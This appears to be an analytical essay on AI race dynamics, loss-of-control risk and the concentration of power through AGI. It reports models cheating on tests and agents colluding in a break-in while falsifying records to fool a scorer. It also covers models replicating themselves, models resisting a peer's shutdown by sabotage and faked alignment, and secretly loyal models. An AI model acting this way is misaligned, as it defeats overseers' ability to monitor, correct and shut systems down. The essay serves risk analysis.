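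Secret progress makes restraint harder. A firm that speeds up in secret can build a lead before its rival responds, and then keeps that lead. In the invented example, with a discount rate of 25% a year and a 12% yearly risk, restraint holds only if a secret sprint becomes visible within about eight months. At a 15% yearly risk, the limit is twenty months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research, so that progress would stay hidden for less time.

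Fudenberg and Koh favour transparency, while Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge adds to the danger. They differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to rivals, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so the prospect of being caught restrains them. Real developers can change course every month, which makes the second model the better guide on this point, at least where the firms already think the danger is considerable.

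### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk encourages restraint. But Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse catastrophe does not deter either side from racing to deploy AGI, because both sides suffer it whoever goes first.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. There is a 50% chance that AGI is worth 10 to the side that deploys it first and nothing to the other, and a 50% chance that it causes a catastrophe in which each side loses 100. On average, going first is worth 5 minus 50, or −45, and letting the rival go first is worth −50. Both sides would be better off if nobody deployed it, but each would rather go first than second. If each side lost 1,000 in the catastrophe instead of 100, going first would still be better by 5. Tan also expects that smaller disasters along the way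 won't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

The models reach different conclusions because they differ on whether one side's restraint makes the world safer. In Tan's model, the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting removes no danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced system, so the risk falls for both when the leader stops. Fudenberg and Koh's model probably fits a developer with a clear lead, while two developers about to finish at the same time are closer to Tan's.

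Tan proposes to make developers liable for the harm they cause and to share the winner's prize. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan thinks liability would still deter developers beforehand. In Gan's model, if the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, three racing labs would cut their research from 50% of compute to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Sharing the gains from AGI might therefore make the race safer, as well as being fairer.

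### How people play a race game

All of this assumes that developers calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person ran an imaginary company and competed with one other player. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round.

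The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would split the prize and expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Cutting corners together therefore did no harm in the 10% group but greatly reduced expected payoffs in the other two. Yet from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in each of those two groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group and 58% overall.

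Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a 90% maximum would produce more caution than a 60% maximum, and that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players mostly responded to each other. In their simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe more than doubled after the opponent chose it. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each side does what it expects the other to do.

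The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind seemed more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment also differs from an AI race in an important way, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding rivals. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to AI models, including races with three to five players, and found no consistent effect of group size. We shouldn't read much into that result, because in an audit, one small model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The claim that more rivals mean less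 safety therefore still rests on theory.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page text calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

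Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign the accord.

The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. A lab with excellent audits still gains just as much by finishing early. The audits could reduce the danger by getting labs to do more safety work. Gan's model suggests that if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The labs would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

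A fall of more than twenty percentage points would still be well worth having, though the accord doesn't require so large an increase. The outside auditors might also help, because they will see models that the public hasn't, and that kind of access makes secret sprints harder. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a rival may learn nothing from them. The regular meetings could build trust, which would lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, and they would be a natural place to negotiate a limit on speed. Gan points out that such talks may raise antitrust concerns even when they cover only safety standards.

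### Merging the projects

If rivals cause the race, the most direct remedy is to have fewer of them. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. In their first model, with $e$ and $\mu$ at 1, merging five teams into two lowers the risk from 80% to 50%, and merging them all into one removes it, because a single team gains nothing by cutting corners. The model assumes that any team can make its system completely safe by going slowly enough. In practice, a single team could still fail because nobody knows how to make the system safe, and it would also hold a great deal of power.

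Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation helps in some circumstances, and Dziuda suggests combining it with support for the remaining firms so that they can pursue both safety and progress. They also see merit in a public project that puts safety first, because it could make private developers more cautious. US competition law doesn't necessarily prevent developers from cooperating. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research joint ventures case by case, under a "rule of reason".

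A national merger leaves foreign rivals in the race, and it may make them more hostile. With three American companies and one foreign project, $\mu$ at 1 and an enmity of 0.5 between all of them, the risk is 50%. If the American companies merge and enmity stays the same, two teams remain and the risk falls to zero. But if the merger turns a commercial race into a contest between states, and enmity rises to 1, the risk returns to 50%.

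A merged project could pool its members' chips and researchers, which might put it much further ahead of a foreign rival. This is the best argument for merging when such a rival remains, since a bigger lead leaves more time for precautions. The argument holds only if the project uses its lead for safety and the rival can't catch up by stealing the weights or training on the model's answers. Selling its best model to the public would make training on the answers easier, so the project would have to weigh broad access against keeping its lead.

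Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to competition between the United States and China as well as between firms. If so, two national projects could hold back without a world government, but only if both governments believed the danger was high and each could see within months what the other was building. The second condition may be harder for states to meet than for companies, because a government can classify its research and keep outside evaluators away.

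## How loss-of-control risk changes with more copies and more developers

Racing can make each developer less careful, but having more developers would add risk even without that effect, because each one is another chance for somebody to build a system that escapes human control. Copies of an existing system, however, have the same weights and therefore the same faults. Another copy of a safe model adds little danger, but if the model is unsafe, its copies are likely to go wrong together.

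### The weakest developer

Suppose that each of $n$ developers has a probability $p$ of building a system that people lose control of, and that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 20 developers each have a 2% chance of losing control of their AGI, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 33%. If the failures were perfectly correlated, perhaps because all 20 relied on a safety method that works for everyone or for no one, the chance would stay at 2%. The true figure is probably between the two. If half of each developer's 2% came from a flaw they all shared and the other half were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 19%.

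Developers also differ in how careful they are. If 19 of 20 developers each have a 0.5% risk of failure and the last has a 20% risk, the chance of at least one failure is 27%, even though the average risk per developer is about 1.5%. Halving the risk at all 19 careful developers would lower the total to 24%, while reducing the careless developer's risk to 2% would lower it to 11%.

These sums hold $p$ fixed, although more rivals may raise it, and assume that every developer's system is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Most importantly, they assume that one failure is enough to cause one. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 milder failures, in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both exceeding the agent's task and some deception. None caused a catastrophe, so a "failure" in these sums has to mean something much worse,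 or something that happens when AI is much more capable.

If people and other AI systems could contain the first failure, a catastrophe might require two or three failures at once, which would change how the risk grows with more copies and more developers.

| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Risk if 20 developers fail independently | Risk if they all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 2% |
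| Two | 6% | 2% |
| Three | 0.7% | 2% |

Having more independent developers makes it more likely that at least one AI system fails, but less likely that several fail at once. Whether having many different systems is safer therefore depends mostly on whether the others can contain one that fails.

### How much developers differ

Nobody can measure a developer's chance of losing control of AGI. The closest available measurements show how often current models cheat, meaning that they get a good score without doing the task. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker of such tests. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the range across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

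The nonprofit Center for AI Safety found a similarly wide range with a different test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a cheating probability of 11% for Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 (the second lowest), and 75% to 78% for DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok.

A developer can influence these rates. AISI tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five broke the rules unprompted, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. Gray Swan also attributes cheating to training, because a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work.

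Cheating on a test is very different from escaping human control, so the 62.8% figure shouldn't be used in the formula. But the results make it unlikely that all developers have roughly the same $p$, so the example with one careless developer is probably more realistic than the one with 20 equal ones.

It is less clear which developer is the careless one. Gray Swan also tested whether malicious instructions hidden in a model's input could take over the model. Attackers succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3%, although another Google model had the worst cheating score. They succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A government also cannot identify the weakest developer just by looking for published weights. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* notes that open-weight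 models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the models that cheated most often, but two closed models had the highest rates.

### What more copies add

With more copies, rare faults become common. If a million agents each had one chance to cheat every day and took it 0.8% of the time, there would be 8,000 cases of cheating a day. Gray Swan, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wants rates "very close to 0%" for this reason. Copies also work in parallel, so a large group can sometimes finish in a day what would take one agent months. That leaves people less time to notice a problem and step in.

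Copies can also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. Many had tasks that OpenAI didn't realize were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

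The agents' written reasoning shows that most were looking for information about how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers they hadn't reached in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, but about 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified steps.

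As a group, the agents achieved things that one agent probably couldn't have, even with much more time. Some agents assigned work to others. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research model, which may have made cooperation easier. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the sender and the reader were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

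The break-in also shows that copies' failures can be closely correlated. Of the 533 agents using the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part, but METR found none that alerted a human. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. Some agents reasoned that they had nobody to tell, so a reporting channel might have helped.

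This wasn't a loss of control that people could no longer correct. The agents sometimes worked against each other, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. The attack died down when many of the agents' runs ended and Hugging Face cut off their access.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, still found the incident alarming, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Cotra expects that by early 2027 frontier agents will probably be able to keep a group of copies running secretly inside an AI company. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company, and by then governments and armies might depend on the company's systems.

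Each step of this sequence could fail, and a company that saw the first step would presumably try hard to prevent the second. Some readers of the essay replied that OpenAI could have run the tests on machines with no internet connection. That would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it isn't a general solution, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from its connections to other systems.

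Restricting public access would hardly have helped, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that made up 95% of the attackers. A company that sells nothing can still run tens of thousands of copies for its own research. This danger depends more on how many copies a developer runs internally, and how closely it watches them, than on how many customers it has.

### Copies that nobody can switch off

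OpenAI could stop its agents because it owned the machines they ran on. Stopping them would be much harder if copies ran on other people's computers, which could happen if an AI system copied itself there or its developer published the weights.

Tests of whether models can copy themselves show rapid improvement. In 2025, *RepliBench* divided the problem into 86 tasks, which covered obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, starting up on new machines and continuing to run there. Five frontier models succeeded at many tasks but didn't yet pose a credible threat. In May 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether models could break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy there. Its paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), reports that the success rate rose within a year from 6% with Anthropic's Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, and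 from 0% with OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. A small Chinese model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread across four machines on three continents after a single instruction.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, says in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that we are approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Critics quoted in the same article compare the test environments to "soft jelly" because the servers were much easier to break into than well-defended ones. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using self-replicating agents than about AI getting out of control on its own.

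Size also makes it harder for an AI system to hide on scattered computers. Kimi K3 needs dozens of specialised chips and has about a hundred times as many parameters as Qwen3.6-27B. The systems that could hide most easily are therefore small ones, which at any given time are less capable than the frontier. This protection weakens as smaller models come to match what larger ones could do earlier. A closed model would also have to get its weights out of its developer's data centre first, while an open one can use a public download.

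Self-copying increases the number of surviving agents but not their variety. *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a study from November 2026, points out that an agent copying its own files makes a perfect copy, so the study does not count this as Darwinian evolution. This helps defenders somewhat, because a way of detecting or tricking one copy should work on the others.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies can remain on many separate machines without any hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively and even encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month, it could publish a corrected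 version but couldn't make anyone switch to it.

People who download a model can retrain it and pass the result to others who retrain it again, and any of them can introduce a new fault, deliberately or by accident. A person who retrains a model therefore counts partly as another developer in the formula for independent failures. If a thousand people retrained a capable model and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making it uncontrollable, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and most of these people would have too few chips to run many copies, but one release can still add many sources of failure.

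Developers can make some safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues find that this can work for whole areas of science, such as parts of biology, but works less well for tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. This makes the method less useful for preventing loss of control, because whether a model follows its user's intentions is a tendency and depends little on which facts it has learned.

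### Whether AIs can check one another

The main argument for having many AI systems is that the reliable ones can watch the others. In the example of 20 developers with a 2% risk each, the overall risk would fall from 33% to 3.9% if other systems stopped 90% of failures. They would have to stop about 95% to bring it down to 2%, the same as with one developer and no outside checks.

The Hugging Face case provides some support. The company's own AI noticed the intruders, and a model from a different developer then analysed the attack. But both happened after the break-in, and we can't tell from one success whether such checks would reach 95%.

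Barak gives a theoretical reason for optimism in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Barak argues that present models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model's failures are related to the task it was given. A model may find a loophole or ignore an obvious limit, but it doesn't pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, a model writing code and a model checking that code have different tasks and no shared goal that would lead them to collude. The monitor can then be at least as strong as the model it watches, and adding more monitors catches more failures.

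The break-in partly supports this view. The agents' cheating was related to their tasks, and METR found that they seldom reasoned about hiding anything from people. But agents with different tasks also joined a project that nobody had assigned, and some gave up their own chances for it. This weakens the assumption that different tasks will keep AI systems from working together, though it doesn't directly refute Barak, because none of the agents had been told to monitor the others.

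*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested whether a model would protect another model from being shut down without being told to. Every model tested did so in some way, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. They introduced errors into their answers, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to be aligned or copied weights elsewhere. A model used to monitor another might therefore not report a fault if doing so would get the other model shut down. Using a monitor from a rival company may not solve the problem, since models from rival companies behaved the same way.

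Shared training data may explain the similarity. The researchers suggest that models have picked up the human habit of protecting others, though they also consider a more general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). Developers train on much of the same public text, and distillation trains one developer's model on the answers of another's. Both practices make different developers' systems more likely to fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one fails but makes it harder for one system to catch another's mistakes.

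Adding monitors helps much less when they share blind spots. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, three monitors together miss only 0.1%. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, three monitors together miss about 5%, and so do a hundred.

METR faced a version of this problem in its own investigation. The investigators had six days to read more than a thousand very long records, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. Its analysis often favored the agent whose record it was reading. In one case it failed to say plainly that an agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them but couldn't rule it out. They also say they could not have finished in time without AI help, so doing without AI monitors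 isn't realistic either.

Barak acknowledges that more capable models may develop secret, long-term goals, and wants developers to monitor models throughout training to catch such goals early. Barak adds that even bounded failures could be extremely harmful once AI does important enough work, such as building its own successors. Misalignment could then shrink or grow from one generation to the next.

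### Whether closed models could stop an open one

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that open models add little to the risk of an AI takeover. Closed models are about six months ahead, so if they are aligned and an open model is dangerous, they have that long to warn people and prepare. After that, the balance should still favour the defenders. The defenders would also have more chips. An uncontrolled open model on a few thousand hacked computers would face far more copies of better models, running in the largest data centres.

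Alexander says the argument holds only if the closed models are aligned, and admits that nobody currently knows how to align AI. If the leading closed model is itself unsafe, its lead adds to the danger, because the most capable system would fail before anyone else has a comparable model to stop it. The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, and so are the two worst cheaters on Gray Swan's list. Even an aligned closed model may fail to recognise a danger it shares with an open model, especially if the open model learned from its answers.

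Alexander's argument is a fairly good reason not to fear an open model that goes wrong while the leading models are sound, but it doesn't show that they are sound. It also depends on somebody using the six months to prepare, and protection against a takeover may take even longer to build than protection against hackers.

### Losing control without any failure

The formula at the start of this section counts systems that go wrong, but people could also lose control if every system worked well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a path that others call gradual disempowerment. People hand over important decisions to AI, gradually lose the ability to influence them, and end up with no realistic way to regain it. Nobody has to die, and people may even be prosperous, so a smooth post-scarcity transition could still end in this loss of control.

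Suppose a city lets AI run its water supply and stops training engineers because the AI makes fewer mistakes than they did. Twenty years later, the AI proposes a plan that residents dislike, and nobody in the city can tell whether a different plan would work. The AI hasn't disobeyed or deceived anyone, and a second AI that checked its calculations would find nothing wrong. If thousands of other institutions had done the same, people would have no obvious place to start taking control back.

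Delegation doesn't have to lead to disempowerment. The city could, for example, keep a few engineers and have them run the system by hand for one week each year. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people may keep the final say, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Only the permanent loss of all three would count as disempowerment, and the argument describes that as a possibility without showing that it is likely.

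The number of copies matters more here than the number of unsafe developers, because cheap and plentiful copies make it attractive to delegate almost everything to AI. Broad access could speed this up, since an organisation that kept people in charge might lose business to one that didn't. If many institutions rely on the same model, one fault can affect all of them at once. One advantage of having several developers is that a city can switch models if the one running its water supply is faulty. But the replacement would also be an AI, and the city would still need somebody who understands the water supply well enough to know when to switch.

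## What narrow access does to political power

A city that uses AI to run its water supply also loses engineers who could refuse an improper order. National governments depend on many more such people. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to draft the orders and technicians to keep the power on, and some of them may refuse. AGI could take over much of this work. If only a few people control the AGI, they may be able to take or keep power with hardly anyone else's cooperation.

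A plot that needs few people is much easier to keep secret. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of warning somebody. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number needed to 20, that chance rises to 82%. Real soldiers and officials watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning, so their decisions aren't independent, and large plots succeed more often than the first figure suggests.

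### How AGI could replace a coup's supporters

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. In the simplest case, a government openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems because the systems are cheaper and work better, and sets them up to obey the head of state. Nobody needs to be planning a coup at that stage, but if the leader later gives an illegal order, nobody is left to refuse it. Barak similarly worries that AI systems in government offices would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if told to go after the government's opponents. Replacing human guards with AI would also help dictators already in power, who often have reason to fear their own guards.

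The leaders of an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, serving them when it mattered and behaving normally the rest of the time. If the model passed its security tests and the army installed it in military robots, the robots could later carry out a coup. If the model also helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Developers can already change what a hosted model does without users noticing. Anthropic's Fable 5 at first redirected requests to a weaker model, without telling the user, if they looked like distillation, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). AI researchers objected, and within two days of the release Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. The switch was meant as a safeguard, but the researchers could object only because they had found out about it, and anyone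 building in a secret loyalty would hide it more carefully.

Finally, the holders might plan better than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues have in mind superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development. A group with sole use of AGI could set thousands of copies to work finding legal loopholes and weak points in the army's computers, and writing a tailored message for each wavering legislator. The group would need only an AI that obeys, even without any hidden loyalty, and opponents who have nothing comparable.

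A coup also takes force, which AGI alone does not supply. Until factories have built enough robots, the plotters would need armed people or control of the computers that direct existing weapons. The people who maintain the data centres and power stations could also shut them down. These obstacles shrink as machines take over physical work, and people without jobs can't go on strike.

### Companies, governments and a single project

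A company that controls AGI has the model and the experts, but no army, police or power to arrest anyone. To seize power, its leaders would have to make the state's systems secretly loyal to them, build up weapons unnoticed, or win over the people who already have weapons. Courts and regulators can act against the company, customers can leave, and rivals have the skill and motive to expose it. Employees can also speak out, although this check weakens as AI takes over their work.

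A government already has force and legal authority, but if it buys its AI from a company, the company can refuse some uses. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow use of its models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. It also made Anthropic the first US business to be labelled a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

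A company's refusal to help is a weak check on a government that can go to another company. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This makes it harder for one company to capture the state through secret loyalties built into its AI, but it also lets a government choose the supplier most willing to comply. If every supplier complies, the remaining checks are elections, the legislature, the courts and the press.

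The danger is greatest when a government and a single AGI project act together. The research group Forethought examines this case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A project without Western rivals doesn't need to sell its best systems to keep up, so it can more easily reserve them for itself. Fewer outsiders would then have the expertise to detect a secret loyalty in them. The president would probably also pay more attention to a single project than to any one of several, which would make it less independent of the government. The project and the government would then have little reason to expose each other.

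Designing the project well could reduce the danger. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, making the project's capabilities public, and barring it from lobbying or investing in the media. However, a government can cancel a rule that requires a project to sell its products, whereas competition forces a company to sell them. Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but is very unsure, partly because a merger could reduce racing between Western companies.

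### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a state can narrow access to a model it doesn't own. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same model, with strong safeguards on Fable for general use and fewer on Mythos, which only a few Project Glasswing partners received. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected.

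Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Jassy also said that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models were a concern, according to Herrera and Nolan. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

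On June 12, officials spoke with Anthropic for hours. According to the company's side, officials gave it 90 minutes on a 1 p.m. call to take both models down. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as a ban on access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

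On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on releases of these and future models, and to report malicious activity (The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic says its commitments also include early access for government testers and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

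The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the workaround was. With it, Fable had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code that exploited the flaw. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

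On these facts, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, though most of the test results are its own. It also says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

Accounts of how Anthropic behaved contradict each other. Sacks says Amodei refused to fix the problem. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused a fix and that the first call included no details, only a demand to take Fable down.

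It is also unclear whether the order was a punishment. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

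Other evidence suggests the security worry was genuine. The National Security Agency had reportedly pressed for emergency controls before Fable came out, after Anthropic gave Mythos access to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), which is hard to explain as a grudge against Anthropic. Still, the bad relationship probably made the response faster and harsher, and Stimson Center is right that a tool for managing AI risk can double as political leverage. Officials who can withdraw a model without publishing a standard could also withdraw one because its developer had annoyed them.

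The law did little to restrain them. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and confidentially. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries but restricted all foreign nationals, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. A week later, after talks with Anthropic, the government lifted the controls. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Bove notes, an open fight with the administration could have interfered with the sale.

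Users had some protection because they could switch to good models from other companies, such as GPT-5.5 or the open-weight GLM-5.2. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as evidence that American models were unreliable (The Next Web). With a single project, users would have had no comparable alternative. A member of parliament quoted by Nolan said British hospitals had been using Fable, and French politicians warned that other countries could "unplug" infrastructure that France didn't control.

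Amodei had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism. So Anthropic was objecting to the method. A law could require officials to publish a standard, rely on outside tests and allow a quick appeal. Under such a law, the government could still have withdrawn Fable, but it would have had to show why.

### AI for courts, legislatures, press and citizens

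A right of appeal is of little use if the court can't keep up with the government. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak observes that courts and legislatures have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI, and that laws meant to limit government don't anticipate what AI can do, such as identifying anonymous people or making high-stakes decisions in bulk. Barak therefore wants oversight bodies to have strong AI. The press and ordinary citizens should have it too, so that they can scrutinize the government and make themselves heard.

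An AI monitor has some advantages over a human inspector. An agency could safely let the monitor see more secrets, because the agency can erase its memory afterward, and people can't forget what they read. Officials also can't hide wrongdoing from the monitor by handing over more documents than a person could read.

Barak would not rely on AI systems to prevent abuse by the people who give them orders. A model in a classified facility has too little information about the outside world to determine whether its task is part of a power grab, and Barak does not want AI to leak secrets on its own initiative. Davidson and colleagues want developers to design AI that won't assist a coup. These positions are partly compatible, because a model can refuse an order without leaking it. But Barak expects strong pressure for models to refuse less in classified work, and the Pentagon's demand to use models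 for "any lawful purpose" looks like an example.

Would a public model be enough to check a holder with a better model and far more compute? Suppose a government's AI makes millions of decisions, of which $k$ are abuses, such as a tax investigation opened to silence a critic. Overseers examine a random share $f$ of all decisions and recognise an abuse with probability $d$ when they see one. The chance that they find at least one is

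$$1-(1-fd)^k$$

| Number of abuses | Check 1%, recognise half | Check everything, recognise half | Check 1%, recognise 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 39% | Nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% | 1% |

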